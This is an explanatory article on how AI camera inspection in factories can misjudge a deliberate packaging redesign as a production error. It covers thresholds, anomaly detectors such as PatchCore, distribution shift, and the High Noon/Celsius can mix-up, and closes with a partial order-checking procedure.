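# When AI quality inspection mistakes a new product design for a production error

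## How camera inspection works and what a design change does to it

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured goods as they pass along a production line. The software compares an image of each unit with a standard for how a good unit looks, and a machine removes the units that fail. The *specification* is the record of what the unit now being made should look like, including its approved artwork. A *production error* is a departure from the current specification, such as a torn label or the wrong can. A *design change* is a deliberate, approved change in how a product or its packaging looks. It can leave the inspection standard out of date, and good units may then fail as if they had production errors.

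A Nestlé plant in Osthofen, Germany, had this problem with plastic measuring scoops. The plant drops a scoop into each canister before filling it with nutritional powder for adults. According to Vision Systems Design's *Nestlé Automates Inspection of Plastic Scoops in Adult Nutrition Products* (2023), the company replaced its red or green scoops with transparent ones because the pigments made the plastic hard to recycle. The plant's camera system had checked for a scoop by counting coloured pixels. The transparent scoops produced no coloured pixels, and their clear plastic reflected the grey aluminium seal, making scoop and seal appear the same grey, so the system could no longer verify that the scoops were there.

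In the meantime the plant put an employee on each shift to watch the canisters and pull out those without a scoop. Armando Simoni, a technician there, said the job was hard after an hour. SICK's *Artificial intelligence at Nestlé* (2022), an account by the sensor company that supplied the replacement, gives the filling speed as over 80 cans a minute, while the trade magazine gives 40 to 80.

The replacement was a neural network trained on images of scoops. Development began in April 2021, and the system went into production in June 2022. The first round of training gave poor results, so the engineers added pictures of scoops lying in many orientations. They ended up with two networks, for different canister widths. The system also had to accept both kinds of scoop for a while because Nestlé wanted to use up the coloured ones. At first, a missing scoop stopped the line until someone added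 one. In 2023, the plant fitted a mechanism that pushes the canister off the line instead. SICK claims an error rate "approaching zero" and Simoni reports nearly 100% accuracy, but neither gives the number of canisters tested.

Neither account records that the old system rejected good canisters. It would have counted zero coloured pixels in an empty canister too, so if left running it would presumably have failed every canister, but the plant may have stopped relying on it.

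### From image to ejector

A can on a conveyor trips a sensor, which triggers a lamp and a camera. Software reduces the image to a number and compares it with a *threshold*, the value above which the system rejects the can. The software sends the result to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the line's machinery. If the can fails, the PLC fires a pusher or an air jet, or stops the line. Keyence's *Selecting the Correct Tools for Inspection*, a guide from a maker of such cameras, describes the same sequence. At Osthofen, the camera usually takes about 50 milliseconds to get a result to the PLC.

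In many newer systems the number is an *anomaly score*, which measures how far an image lies from the good examples the system has learned. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the printed casing of Philips electric shavers. The software cuts the casing out of its background and checks the print, and then a detector trained on 50 defect-free images produces an anomaly score and a heat map of the suspect area. Casings that score below the threshold pass, and those above it go to a second model, which identifies the defect (a fingerprint, a smudge, an interrupted print) or refers the casing to a person when its confidence is low. The results are preliminary. The team has timed the steps, which together process fewer than two images a second, but has not yet tested the whole chain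 on a production line.

Inspection results depend heavily on where the threshold is set. In a common method for a simple measurement, described by Quality Magazine, the engineer treats the values of good parts as normally distributed and sets the limits so that about one good part in 1,000 falls beyond them, or one in a million for demanding applications. Bad parts should then fall outside the curve for good parts, though the magazine says only that they "hopefully" will.

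The system makes a *false reject* when it rejects a good unit and an *escape* when it passes a defective one. VDI's *Acceptance test of classifying machine vision systems* (2017), a guideline from the German engineers' association, bases its acceptance test on the rates of these two errors. A stricter threshold reduces escapes but increases false rejects. In *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025), one detector caught 92.2% of defects when the researchers used labelled defects to set its threshold, and 93.8% of its rejects were real defects. With a threshold set from good samples alone, it caught 98.3% of defects, but only 84.7% of its rejects were real. Factories have reason to prefer a stricter threshold. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study from Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, reports that a missed defect in production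 costs significantly more than a false reject.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

What a design change does depends on where the system's standard of a good unit comes from.

In the oldest systems, an engineer writes the inspection standard by hand, as a rule, like the Osthofen pixel count, or as a template. *Machine Vision Automates Inspection at Multinational Margarine Producer* (Vision Systems Design, 2023) describes a larger set of rules, in which cameras on 51 lines compare each tub, film seal and lid with the correct characteristics of that product and stop the line on a mismatch, such as a Swedish lid on a Russian tub. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that template matching needs tightly controlled imaging and handles changes in lighting, orientation and shape poorly. Loosening the rule is a poor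 remedy because a wider tolerance lets more real defects pass, as Yadav (2026) points out in *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity*. After a redesign, the rule still tests for a feature that the product no longer has, though an engineer can read the rule and see why it fails.

A classifier learns from labelled pictures of good and bad units. It can identify the type of defect, which is useful because, as Sapoutzoglou and colleagues point out, each type has its own cause earlier in production, such as a misaligned printing jig or dust on a stencil. But it recognises only the categories in its training data, and factories that work well produce few defects to train on. With so few examples, a classifier may assign an unfamiliar defect to a familiar category with high confidence. It could mislabel a redesigned can in the same way, because its fixed set of categories doesn't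 include new artwork.

Anomaly detectors need only pictures of good units for training. They are often called unsupervised, but Baitieva and colleagues prefer "one-class", since somebody still has to check that the units in the training pictures are good. PatchCore, a widely used detector of this type, stores features of good images and compares each new image with them. Anomaly detectors are appealing partly because they can be quick to set up. Yadav, who works for a vendor, says that fewer than 200 pictures and about 45 minutes of training can be enough. Training on labelled defects may also help less than expected. Baitieva and colleagues tested both approaches on VAD, a set of 5,000 images of one product with more than 20 types of real defect. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random defective unit above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. PatchCore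 scored 88.0% with no defects in its training data, while two models trained on 1,000 defective images scored 88.6% and 89.0%.

A detector of this kind flags whatever departs from its good examples, so it is likely to flag a new design. Even small changes can trigger it. In Control Design's *How to solve the SKU changeover bottleneck with a self-learning vision system* (an SKU, or stock keeping unit, is one sellable variant of a product), Srivatsav Nambi of the vendor Elementary ML describes lines that pass acceptance in March and are flagging good parts by September, and suppliers whose surface finish shifts within specification. He writes that such a system was "wrong about what is normal". To address this, his company builds the standard from live production during a short start-up period and then freezes it. This shortens set-up, but the system then treats whatever the line consistently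 produces as normal, including a label that is consistently misprinted.

### Changes in the picture, the product and the standard

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) writes this as P_tr(x, y) ≠ P_te(x, y), where x is an image, y is its correct label, and the subscripts stand for training and test data. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats anomaly detection as one branch of detecting such inputs. An anomaly detector meant to find torn labels therefore also detects new label designs, because both differ from the training images.

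But knowing that something has shifted is not enough to decide what to do. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same type. On a production line, it helps to ask whether the change is in the imaging, the product's appearance, or what counts as acceptable. Ralph Neubecker of the glassmaker Schott made much the same division in the trade magazine Inspect (2009). He argued that false rejects and escapes depend equally on the inspection equipment, the mix of parts produced, and the quality criteria, so a change in any of them changes overall performance.

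Imaging conditions can change while the cans stay the same, for example when the lamp ages or someone knocks the camera. *NFAD* (2026) describes how changes in light, background, viewpoint or camera move good units away from the learned normal and set off false alarms. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and tilts to images from three datasets, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. The average for RD4AD, another one-class detector, fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Comparisons between benchmarks are weaker evidence. *SPARC* (2026) cites a fall for PatchCore from 99.1% on MVTec AD, the field's standard test, to 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blades photographed under changing conditions, but warns that such gaps mix the effect of the shift with differences in the objects and defects. The warning is justified, since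 Baitieva and colleagues measured 71.9% on blade images without any drift and 70.3% with it. Within the blade set, however, *SPARC* reports substantial losses from viewpoint alone.

The product's *appearance* can change while the camera stays the same. The change is often gradual, as tools wear and material batches vary. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) treats this slow drift as normal in a factory and criticises existing datasets for simulating only abrupt changes. A design change, however, is abrupt, and someone in the company has planned it.

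The standard for accepting a product can change even when the product looks the same. Saito, Kamiya and Hotta (2026), in *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity*, simulate this by treating a type of defect, such as broken wires in a metal grid, as acceptable. They add half of the "broken" images to the training data as good units and test whether the model accepts the other half. They also test the reverse case, in which a previously acceptable blemish becomes a defect. They argue that this differs from ordinary distribution shift because the labels change while the images stay the same.

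At Osthofen the light, the camera and the requirement of one scoop per canister stayed the same, and only the scoop's appearance changed. New packaging artwork usually changes both the appearance and the standard. In the notation above, a new lamp changes P(x), the mix of images, but not P(y|x), the correct label for a given image, while a redesign changes both. A can in the new artwork is a production error the week before the launch, because it is the wrong can on the line, but it is a good can a week later, when a leftover can in the old artwork may be the error. Most published experiments vary the imaging or the definition of a defect, and few if any test redesigned packaging, so their figures apply to it only by analogy.

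### An illustrative line

In this example, which uses invented figures, a line fills 1,200 cans a minute at $0.20 a can, and 0.1% of the cans are defective. The inspection system catches 99% of the defective cans and falsely rejects 0.5% of the good ones. The line speed is feasible, since it equals 20 cans a second and Keyence says the fastest systems inspect up to 100 targets a second, depending on the task. In an hour the line produces the following, rounded to whole cans.

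| | Inspected | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cans | 71,928 | 71,568 | 360 |
| Defective cans | 72 | 1 | 71 |
| All cans | 72,000 | 71,569 | 431 |

The *reject rate*, the share of all inspected units that the system rejects rightly or wrongly, is 431 in 72,000, or about 0.6%. Of those 431 rejects only 71 are defective, about one in six. This can seem odd for a system that catches 99% of defects, but good cans outnumber defective ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among the good cans yields more rejects than there are defects to find. If d is the defective share of production, c the share of defects caught and f the share of good cans falsely rejected, then

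share of rejects that are real defects = d·c / (d·c + (1 − d)·f).

With d = 0.001, c = 0.99 and f = 0.005, this gives 0.165. On a worse-run line with d = 0.01, two-thirds of the same system's rejects would be correct. A test-set figure by itself is therefore a poor guide to performance in a factory. The 93.8% for the medical-manufacturing detector came from a test in which, judging by its other published figures, about half of the images showed defects. If only one item in a thousand were defective, the same error rates would mean that only one or two of every hundred rejects were real defects.

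The invented system's false-reject share of 0.5% is also generous. Baitieva and colleagues set each of eight one-class detectors to miss 2% of the defective parts in VAD, then counted how many good parts still passed. PatchCore passed 16.5% of the good parts, and the best of the eight passed 27.6%. Sharper images may help, since doubling the resolution raised PatchCore's average on this measure across three datasets from 40.9% to 60.0%. Even so, a share of 0.5% assumes an easy task, such as inspecting identical cans under fixed light.

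Suppose new artwork lifts every can's score above the old threshold. The reject rate rises from 0.6% to 100%, and only one reject in a thousand is a real defect, down from one in six. A plant that automatically replaces its rejects would begin to remake the entire run. The share of defects caught would also rise to 100%, so anyone who watched only that figure would think the inspection had improved.

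## Why a new design is scored as a defect

New artwork raises a can's defect score because the software has only the old artwork as a reference. Template-matching systems and anomaly detectors will therefore reject almost any new label. A classifier is less predictable and may pass the new cans, including damaged ones.

### Templates and classifiers

A template matcher stores a picture of the correct label and measures how well each new picture agrees with it. One common measure is the normalised correlation,

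r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where tᵢ and xᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the template and in the new picture, and t̄ and x̄ are the averages over all pixels. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated pictures give about 0. Because the formula subtracts the averages, a uniform change in brightness makes no difference. Take a template of four pixels with the values 10, 10, 200 and 200. Under a brighter lamp the same label might give 30, 30, 220 and 220, and r is still 1. If a new label moves the light band to the middle, the pixels read 10, 200, 200 and 10, and r drops to 0. A system that requires at least 0.9 then rejects every can.

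A tear also lowers r, but usually by less, because it affects a small part of the label while a redesign may change most of it. A flawless label in the new design can therefore score worse than a badly torn label in the old design.

Digital presses are an extreme case of this problem because they can print different content on every sheet. The system in *A Novel Inspection System For Variable Data Printing Using Deep Learning* (2020) compares each scanned print with a reference image, so new content causes no alarm as long as the reference changes with it. The false-alarm rate is the paper's most important measure, since even a rate of 0.1% can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

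A two-class classifier has no stored picture to compare with. It computes one number for "good" and one for "bad", and turns the gap between them into a probability:

P(bad) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_bad − z_good)).

The probabilities of "good" and "bad" always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "neither". The formula also doesn't include how closely the can resembles the training pictures, so a gap of 4 between the two scores gives 98% confidence whether the can is familiar or not.

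The network learned which features separated good cans from bad ones with the old artwork, and new artwork can contain or hide those features by accident. If bare metal was the best sign of a tear, a silver flash printed on the new label might produce a gap of +4, and the classifier would reject good cans with 98% confidence. If dirt used to appear as dark specks on a white label and the new label is black, the gap might be −4, and dirty cans would pass with the same confidence. Either error is possible under the formula, and only a test on the new cans will show which one occurs.

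*Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning et al., 2025), a study of packages handled by Amazon, reports that classifiers trained on damaged goods struggled with artwork that resembles damage, such as a printed hole. The best of these classifiers still reached an overall AUROC of 94.27% on items that had not appeared in training, so a classifier can cope with unfamiliar packaging. But it was trained on most of the study's 29,316 pictures of defective goods, spread over thousands of products. Classifiers with only a few defective examples to learn from did much less well, and a factory that has photographed only one label is in an even weaker position.

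### How PatchCore computes its score

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) describes PatchCore, which uses a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, without training it further. The network turns each small area of a picture, or *patch*, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. PatchCore takes these numbers from the network's middle layers, because the last layers lose local detail and are specialised for telling everyday objects apart. It also averages each patch's features with those of its immediate neighbours, so that a slight movement of the product matters less.

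The vectors from all the good pictures form the *memory bank*. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which uses a variant of PatchCore, gives typical sizes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 patches, and 200 to 300 good pictures yield some 200,000 vectors. Searching all of them for every can would be slow, so PatchCore keeps a subset, chosen so that no discarded vector lies far from one it has kept. In tests by Roth and colleagues, keeping 1% of the bank cut the time per picture from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD only from 99.1% to 99.0%. (The illustrative line, with 20 cans a second, would need it faster still.)

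To score a new picture x, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch to the nearest stored vector and takes the largest of these distances:

s* = max over p in P(x) of [ min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ ].

Here P(x) is the set of patch vectors in the picture, M is the memory bank, and ‖p − m‖ is the straight-line distance. Taking the maximum suits inspection because most defects are small, and one strange patch among 784 is enough to fail the unit. A new logo in one corner can therefore get a can rejected as surely as a whole new label, and the score alone does not show how much of the label has changed.

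The published method then multiplies s* by a weight,

w = 1 − exp(‖p* − m*‖) / Σ exp(‖p* − m‖),

where p* is the worst patch, m* is its nearest stored vector, and the sum runs over the b stored vectors closest to m*. The weight rises when m* is itself unusual among the good examples. It makes little difference to a new label. No stored vector is closer to p* than m* is, so every term in the sum is at least as large as the numerator, and w always lies between 1 − 1/b and 1. With b = 9, the weight can lower a score by 11% at most. The variant in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* drops the weight and averages the distances to the nine nearest stored vectors instead.

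Some redesigns may go unnoticed. PatchCore compares each patch with the whole bank, regardless of where on the label the stored patches came from. PaDiM, a related detector, compares each patch only with those from the same position. If a redesign only moves the logo from left to right, PatchCore may find close matches for most of the label, while PaDiM should flag it. New wording in the old typeface might also get past PatchCore, because patches of small print look much alike.

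### The threshold and the new label

An engineer can set a threshold from good units alone by scoring pictures of them that were not put in the bank, since pictures in the bank would match themselves and score close to zero. The engineer then chooses a threshold that only a set share of these scores exceeds. For the illustrative line's 0.5% false-reject rate, the threshold would fall between the fifth- and sixth-highest scores from 1,000 pictures. With 200 pictures, it would depend on the single highest score.

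Published error counts often come from a more favourable threshold than one set from good pictures alone. Roth and colleagues report only 42 wrong verdicts in 1,725 test pictures, using the threshold that maximises F1, a measure that combines the share of defects caught with the share of rejects that are real defects. Finding that threshold requires labelled defects. A threshold set from good pictures controls false rejects only for cans that resemble those pictures, so it does not control them for cans with a new design.

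This invented example uses two numbers per feature vector and three patches per can, and omits the weight. The bank holds one vector for the white background, (0, 0), one for the red stripe, (6, 0), and one for the black lettering, (0, 8). The threshold, set from the good cans, is 1.5.

On a good can with the old artwork, the background patch is at (0.3, 0.4), which is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the nearest stored vector. The stripe is 0.6 away and the lettering 0.8. The can's score is the largest of these distances, 0.8, so it passes. A tear in the background moves that patch to (3, 4), a distance of 5, and the can fails. In the new design the stripe is green, which moves its patch to (6, 8). The nearest stored vector, the one for the lettering, is 6 away, so the can scores 6 and also fails.

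| Can | Background | Stripe | Lettering | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old artwork, good | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pass |
| Old artwork, torn | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.0 | Reject |
| New artwork, good | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | Reject |
| New artwork, torn | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | Reject |

Real cans vary a little, but not enough for any new can to pass. If the green patch on every new can lies within 1.5 of (6, 8), it lies at least 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 from everything in the bank, so every new can scores at least 4.5, three times the threshold. In general, this kind of detector rejects every unit of a new design if some part of the design lies further from the bank than the threshold plus the variation between units.

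The torn can in the new artwork scores 6, the same as the good one, because the stripe sets the maximum and the tear no longer affects the score. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would let the new cans pass, but torn cans of either design would pass too.

### Other anomaly detectors

Reconstruction detectors also score a new design as a defect, but they do so without a memory bank. They use a network trained to redraw pictures of good units, and the score is the difference between the original picture and the redrawn one. A network trained only on the old label is likely to redraw the new one badly. It may still redraw it well, because such networks can learn to copy any picture they are given. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this copying as the main problem with the approach, because the network then reproduces defects too and the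 score stays low.

Teacher-student detectors compare two networks. The teacher is fixed and computes features from an image, and the student is trained to reproduce those features using only pictures of good units. At inspection, the score is the difference between their outputs. The student was not trained on images with a green stripe, so the outputs will probably differ there. *NFAD* splits this difference into a part that comes from the unit itself and a part that comes from imaging conditions such as lighting, and improves detection by removing an estimate of the imaging part. New artwork is part of the unit, so this correction should leave most of the artwork's effect on the score.

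Some detectors err towards acceptance rather than rejection. NSA trains on good pictures with artificial damage blended in. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on pictures of aero-engine blades, it tended to miss real defects, while PatchCore and the teacher-student detector RD4AD marked sound areas as defective when the conditions changed. But Zhang's team attributes NSA's misses to the blades' varying position and size, which caused much of the artificial damage to land in the background.

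### Losses measured when good units change

Benchmarks mostly report these losses as a fall in AUROC, which can hide the rejection of good units. AUROC depends only on how the units' scores rank, not on a threshold. If all good cans of a new design scored 6 and all defective ones scored 9, the AUROC would be 100%, but a threshold of 1.5 would reject every can.

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, measured both the false-reject rate and the AUROC. His basic detector works much like PatchCore but uses a newer network and averages the five largest patch distances. On pictures of bottles from MVTec AD, he set the threshold so that 5% of good bottles failed. When he added random noise to the pictures of good bottles, all of them failed. The AUROC dropped from 100% to 74.2%, which suggests the detector was weakened but not useless. The bottles may be an extreme case, since the same noise lowered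 the average AUROC on four other products only from 98.9% to 98.8%. Muhamath gives no false-reject figures for those four, and their false-reject rates could have risen sharply even though the AUROC barely changed.

AeBAD, the dataset Zhang and colleagues built from their blade pictures, tests changes made with a real camera. Its main part has 521 pictures of good blades for training and 1,639 pictures for testing. One group of test pictures matches the training conditions, and the others have a new background, new lighting or new camera positions.

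Other researchers alter existing pictures by computer. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) made four kinds of change (brightness, contrast, blur and noise) to pictures of the 15 products in MVTec AD, at severity level 3. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same changes at level 5, on MVTec AD and on Real-IAD, which covers 30 products. The table gives PatchCore's AUROC on AeBAD (from Zhang and colleagues) and on the altered pictures (from Liao and colleagues).

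| Dataset | Change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeBAD, single blades | Background | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| AeBAD, single blades | Lighting | 75.2 | 74.6 |
| AeBAD, single blades | Viewpoint | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| MVTec AD | Brightness | 98.8 | 91.9 |
| MVTec AD | Blur | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| MVTec AD | Noise | 98.8 | 80.2 |
| MVTec AD | Contrast | 98.8 | 60.9 |
| Real-IAD | Blur | 90.4 | 76.8 |
| Real-IAD | Brightness | 90.4 | 62.6 |
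| Real-IAD | Noise | 90.4 | 60.3 |
| Real-IAD | Contrast | 90.4 | 49.7 |

On the blades, only the new viewpoint lowered scores much. RD4AD shows the same pattern, scoring 82.4% under the training conditions, 85.5% in new light and 71.9% from new positions. Blades are hard to inspect in any conditions, and PatchCore scored only 75.2% on them before any change.

The computer-made changes hurt detection more, but partly for a reason that may not apply to a redesign. Very low contrast makes defects hard to see, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, so no detector could rank the units well. A tear in a new label, however, may be as visible as one in the old label. Their more relevant finding is that a shift raises anomaly scores overall, and by different amounts in different patches, as the green stripe does in the example.

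In a related test, *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) recoloured the backgrounds in MVTec AD and VisA (10,821 pictures) but left the objects unchanged. A redesign instead changes the product's colour against the same background.

Detectors have improved since PatchCore. *NFAD* reports the best AeBAD result in its own comparison, an average AUROC of 91.0%, with 86.0% from new viewpoints. RAD, another detector from 2026, reached 99.6% on MVTec AD but only 74.8% on the AeBAD blades. Liao and colleagues raised PatchCore's average on the altered MVTec AD pictures from 81.1% to 91.3% by adapting it to a sample of the changed images, but their method reached only 71.0% on Real-IAD.

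MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, focuses on lighting. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenarios as more advanced. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, says it has eight scenarios and more than 8,000 pictures, and that the test pictures can have lighting that doesn't appear in the training pictures. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the AU-PRO score of one detector, MSFlow, was 51.1% worse on the test set with mixed lighting than on the standard one. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect the heat map covers while few sound pixels trigger a false alarm. The paper also reports that mainstream detectors score below 30% on the hardest products, including a can.

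Lighting does not always matter so much. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of another detector on MVTec AD 2 and compared each lighting condition with regular light. Overexposure raised the AUROC by about 1 point, and underexposure lowered it by 3 to 4. Among conditions that covered more than one product, the largest drop was 6.7 points. These figures are rough because each product has only 4 to 12 defect-free images per condition. With four such images, a single one that scores above all the defects lowers the AUROC by 25 points.

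Amazon's Kaputt dataset comes closer to the problem of changing packages. It has 238,421 pictures of 48,376 items, taken from above under constant light, so most of the variation comes from the goods themselves and how they lie in the tray. The detector has to judge each test picture by comparing it with up to three reference pictures of the same item, most of them undamaged. The anomaly detectors that Höfer and colleagues tried reached an AUROC of at most 56.96%, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the variation in pose and appearance and the small number of reference pictures.

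Kaputt is also the only one of these datasets in which the packaging may differ between the reference picture and the item under test. Höfer and colleagues say this may affect a limited number of reference pictures, but they did not set out to test its effect and give no separate score for those cases. The low score therefore doesn't show how much a redesign harms performance, and there is no score from before a redesign to compare it with.

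*Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark for Shampoo Bottle* (2026) presents a dataset of pictures of scratches, leaks, folds and bubbles on shampoo bottles of different product variants. Its annotators avoided labelling a bottle as defective merely because of its colour or appearance, so a model trained on these labels has some chance of learning to tell damage from design. But the variants are different products sold at the same time, rather than old and new versions of one product, and a detector that handles many known designs may still reject a new one.

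## Why the image alone cannot show whether a change was intended

Even a better detector could not determine from the image alone whether a change was intended, because the image doesn't show what was ordered. Suppose a plant fills ordinary cans for most of the year and cans with holiday artwork for certain orders. A holiday can looks the same whether it was made for a holiday order or ended up in an ordinary one by mistake.

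### The argument

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, state the general point formally for surveillance video. A hospital may treat a person without a mask as an anomaly during a flu outbreak but not at other times. A pedestrian on the road is normal in most street footage and abnormal on a freeway. They therefore assume that the correct label depends on two things only, the video and the definition of an anomaly then in force. For a can, let x be the image, z the specification in force and y the correct verdict, so that

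y = F(x, z).

The rest follows in three steps:

1. For a holiday can x*, F(x*, holiday order) = good, and F(x*, ordinary order) = production error.
2. A system that receives only the image computes some function g(x), so it has a single verdict, g(x*), for that can.
3. Whichever verdict that is, it is wrong on one of the two orders.

This holds for any g, from a pixel count to the largest neural network, and for a person who sees the can but not the order. Sharper pictures and more training data don't help, because the correct verdict on the same picture depends on the order.

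The system's error rate depends on how common each case is. If a share q of the holiday cans reaching the camera belong to holiday orders, the best possible g misjudges a share of them equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. With q = 0.98, the best g accepts every holiday can, so it is right 98% of the time but catches none of the mix-ups. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because holiday cans receive the same anomaly scores whether or not they belong to holiday orders. The AUROC for telling the two apart is therefore 50%.

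In the earlier notation, a redesign changes P(y|x), but Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, P(y|x, z) stays the same when the definition changes. A system that takes the specification as an input could therefore follow a redesign without learning a new rule for what counts as good. They add that this result is theoretical and in practice depends on how well the model uses the definition.

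This argument applies to a single image, and images from a whole run provide more evidence. If every can changes at once, a changeover to a new design is more likely than a thousand identical tears, but a delivery of the wrong cans would also change them all at once.

### Errors that do not look like damage

An engineer might object that production errors usually look like damage and redesigns do not. A torn label has ragged edges and exposes bare metal, whatever design is printed on it. A system that recognised tears, dents and leaks could ignore the design and would not need the order.

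The objection is right about damage. If a torn can is wrong under every specification the plant uses, then F(x, z) doesn't vary with z and the image is enough. *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark for Shampoo Bottle* gives labelling rules for scratches, leaks and folds that don't depend on which shampoo is in the bottle. A scratch is a long strip, a leak is a flowing pattern with irregular edges, and a fold is an uneven area with blurred boundaries. Folded labels also count as folds.

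Many production errors leave the product undamaged. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, 2026) presents photographs of assembled electrical panels, 99 without defects and 53 with them. The defects include swapped power-cable colours, missing screws and a missing red protective cap. Both cables in a swapped pair may be undamaged, and only the wiring plan determines which colour goes where.

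Researchers call errors of this kind *logical anomalies*, because the unit breaks a rule without necessarily looking damaged. *EviRef* (2026) detects them by estimating three families of rules from a few dozen pictures of normal units and scoring how far each inspected unit departs from those rules. This method can catch errors that leave no visible damage, but its rules come from pictures of the current design, so it would still treat a new design that breaks one of them as an error.

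Even a visible flaw may or may not count as a defect, depending on the specification. Saito and colleagues reclassified small flaws and measured how well detectors followed the change once their training images matched the new definition. On the reclassified flaws alone, PatchCore's AUROC was about the level of guessing, at 50.75% when defects became acceptable and 50.23% when acceptable artificial blemishes became defects. The team's own method, RePaste, scored 86.88% and 83.75%. They attribute PatchCore's result to the pruning of its memory bank, which they say removes rare features. This explanation seems a little odd, since PatchCore's pruning method should keep unusual vectors. The flaws were small, such as scratches and dust, so the scores don't carry over to redesigned packaging.

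A system that checks only for damage would stop flagging new artwork, but it would also pass the wrong product whenever the packaging was in good condition.

### The High Noon recall

On 29 July 2025, High Noon, an American brand of canned vodka seltzer, recalled two production lots of its 12-can Beach Variety packs. The company explained the recall in *High Noon Announces Recall of its Vodka Seltzer Beach Pack (12 Pack)* (2025), a notice on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website. Some packs contained vodka seltzer in cans printed as Celsius Astro Vibe, a blue-raspberry energy drink. A packaging supplier that served both brands had shipped empty Celsius cans to High Noon by mistake. High Noon's plant then filled and packed them, according to a Celsius statement reported in *High Noon is recalling some vodka seltzers mislabeled as Celsius energy drinks* (Treisman, 2025).

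The packs left for distributors in eight states between 21 and 23 July and reached retailers in six. The notice reported no illnesses. It told customers to throw the Celsius cans away and advised people who had bought Celsius separately to check theirs. Celsius began an investigation with the supplier and with Gallo, High Noon's parent company.

High Noon did not say how many cans were involved. The lot codes on the affected Celsius cans run from 2:55 to 3:11 on 2 July. If these are filling times, as their format suggests, the error lasted about 16 minutes, long enough to fill about 19,000 cans on the illustrative line. The codes on the recalled packs cover 13 hours on 17 and 18 July, so a short run of wrong cans may have been scattered through a much longer packing run.

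Nothing in these accounts suggests that the printing was faulty. A system that looked only for damage would have passed the cans, and so would one that accepted any clean, consistent new appearance as a redesign. An anomaly detector trained on High Noon's own cans would probably have correctly rejected them all. The strictness that causes false rejects after a redesign is useful when the wrong packaging arrives. Neither account describes the plant's inspection equipment, so it is unclear whether a camera checked the cans.

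The one visible clue was the lid. Celsius sells this drink with a black lid, but the mislabelled cans had silver lids like High Noon's. Silver lids were normal on High Noon's line, so an inspector would have needed Celsius's specification to see that the lid was wrong for this can.

Fabiola Negron of Registrar Corp, which advises companies on FDA rules, said in ProFood World's *What High Noon's Recall Can Teach Us About Quality Assurance* that it was "strange that this issue wasn't caught". She noted that on a fast line, thousands of cans may go by before a periodic check. She recommends checking packaging when it arrives and whenever a new batch goes onto the line, and taking samples during or after filling. The first two checks can catch the wrong cans before anyone fills them, but only if someone compares the cans with the order instead of just looking for damage.

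### Checking each can against the order

The remedy is to give the inspection system z as well as x. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) describes industrial inspection as a "compliance audit against explicit specifications" and builds an inspection plan from written specifications and, where available, pictures of good units. In a packaging plant, the specification can reach the system in several forms. The production order names the product, and the barcode on the can identifies what has arrived. An artwork version number distinguishes the new label from the old one. A reference image shows how the label should look, and written rules cover details such as the lid's colour.

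A barcode check is simple and would probably have stopped the Celsius cans, since the recall notice lists a Celsius barcode for them. But it can't detect a redesign that keeps the old barcode, so the plant also needs the artwork version.

On the illustrative line, a check during a holiday order could run like this:

1. A planner enters the order, with the product's barcode and the artwork version, H1. The company has already approved H1 and stored pictures of good H1 cans.
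2. When the operator starts the order, the inspection computer loads the memory bank and threshold for H1.
3. A scanner reads the barcode on each can. If it differs from the one in the order, the ejector removes the can as the wrong product.
4. If the barcode matches, the software compares the camera's picture with both the old artwork and H1. A can that matches the old artwork better leaves the line as a leftover.
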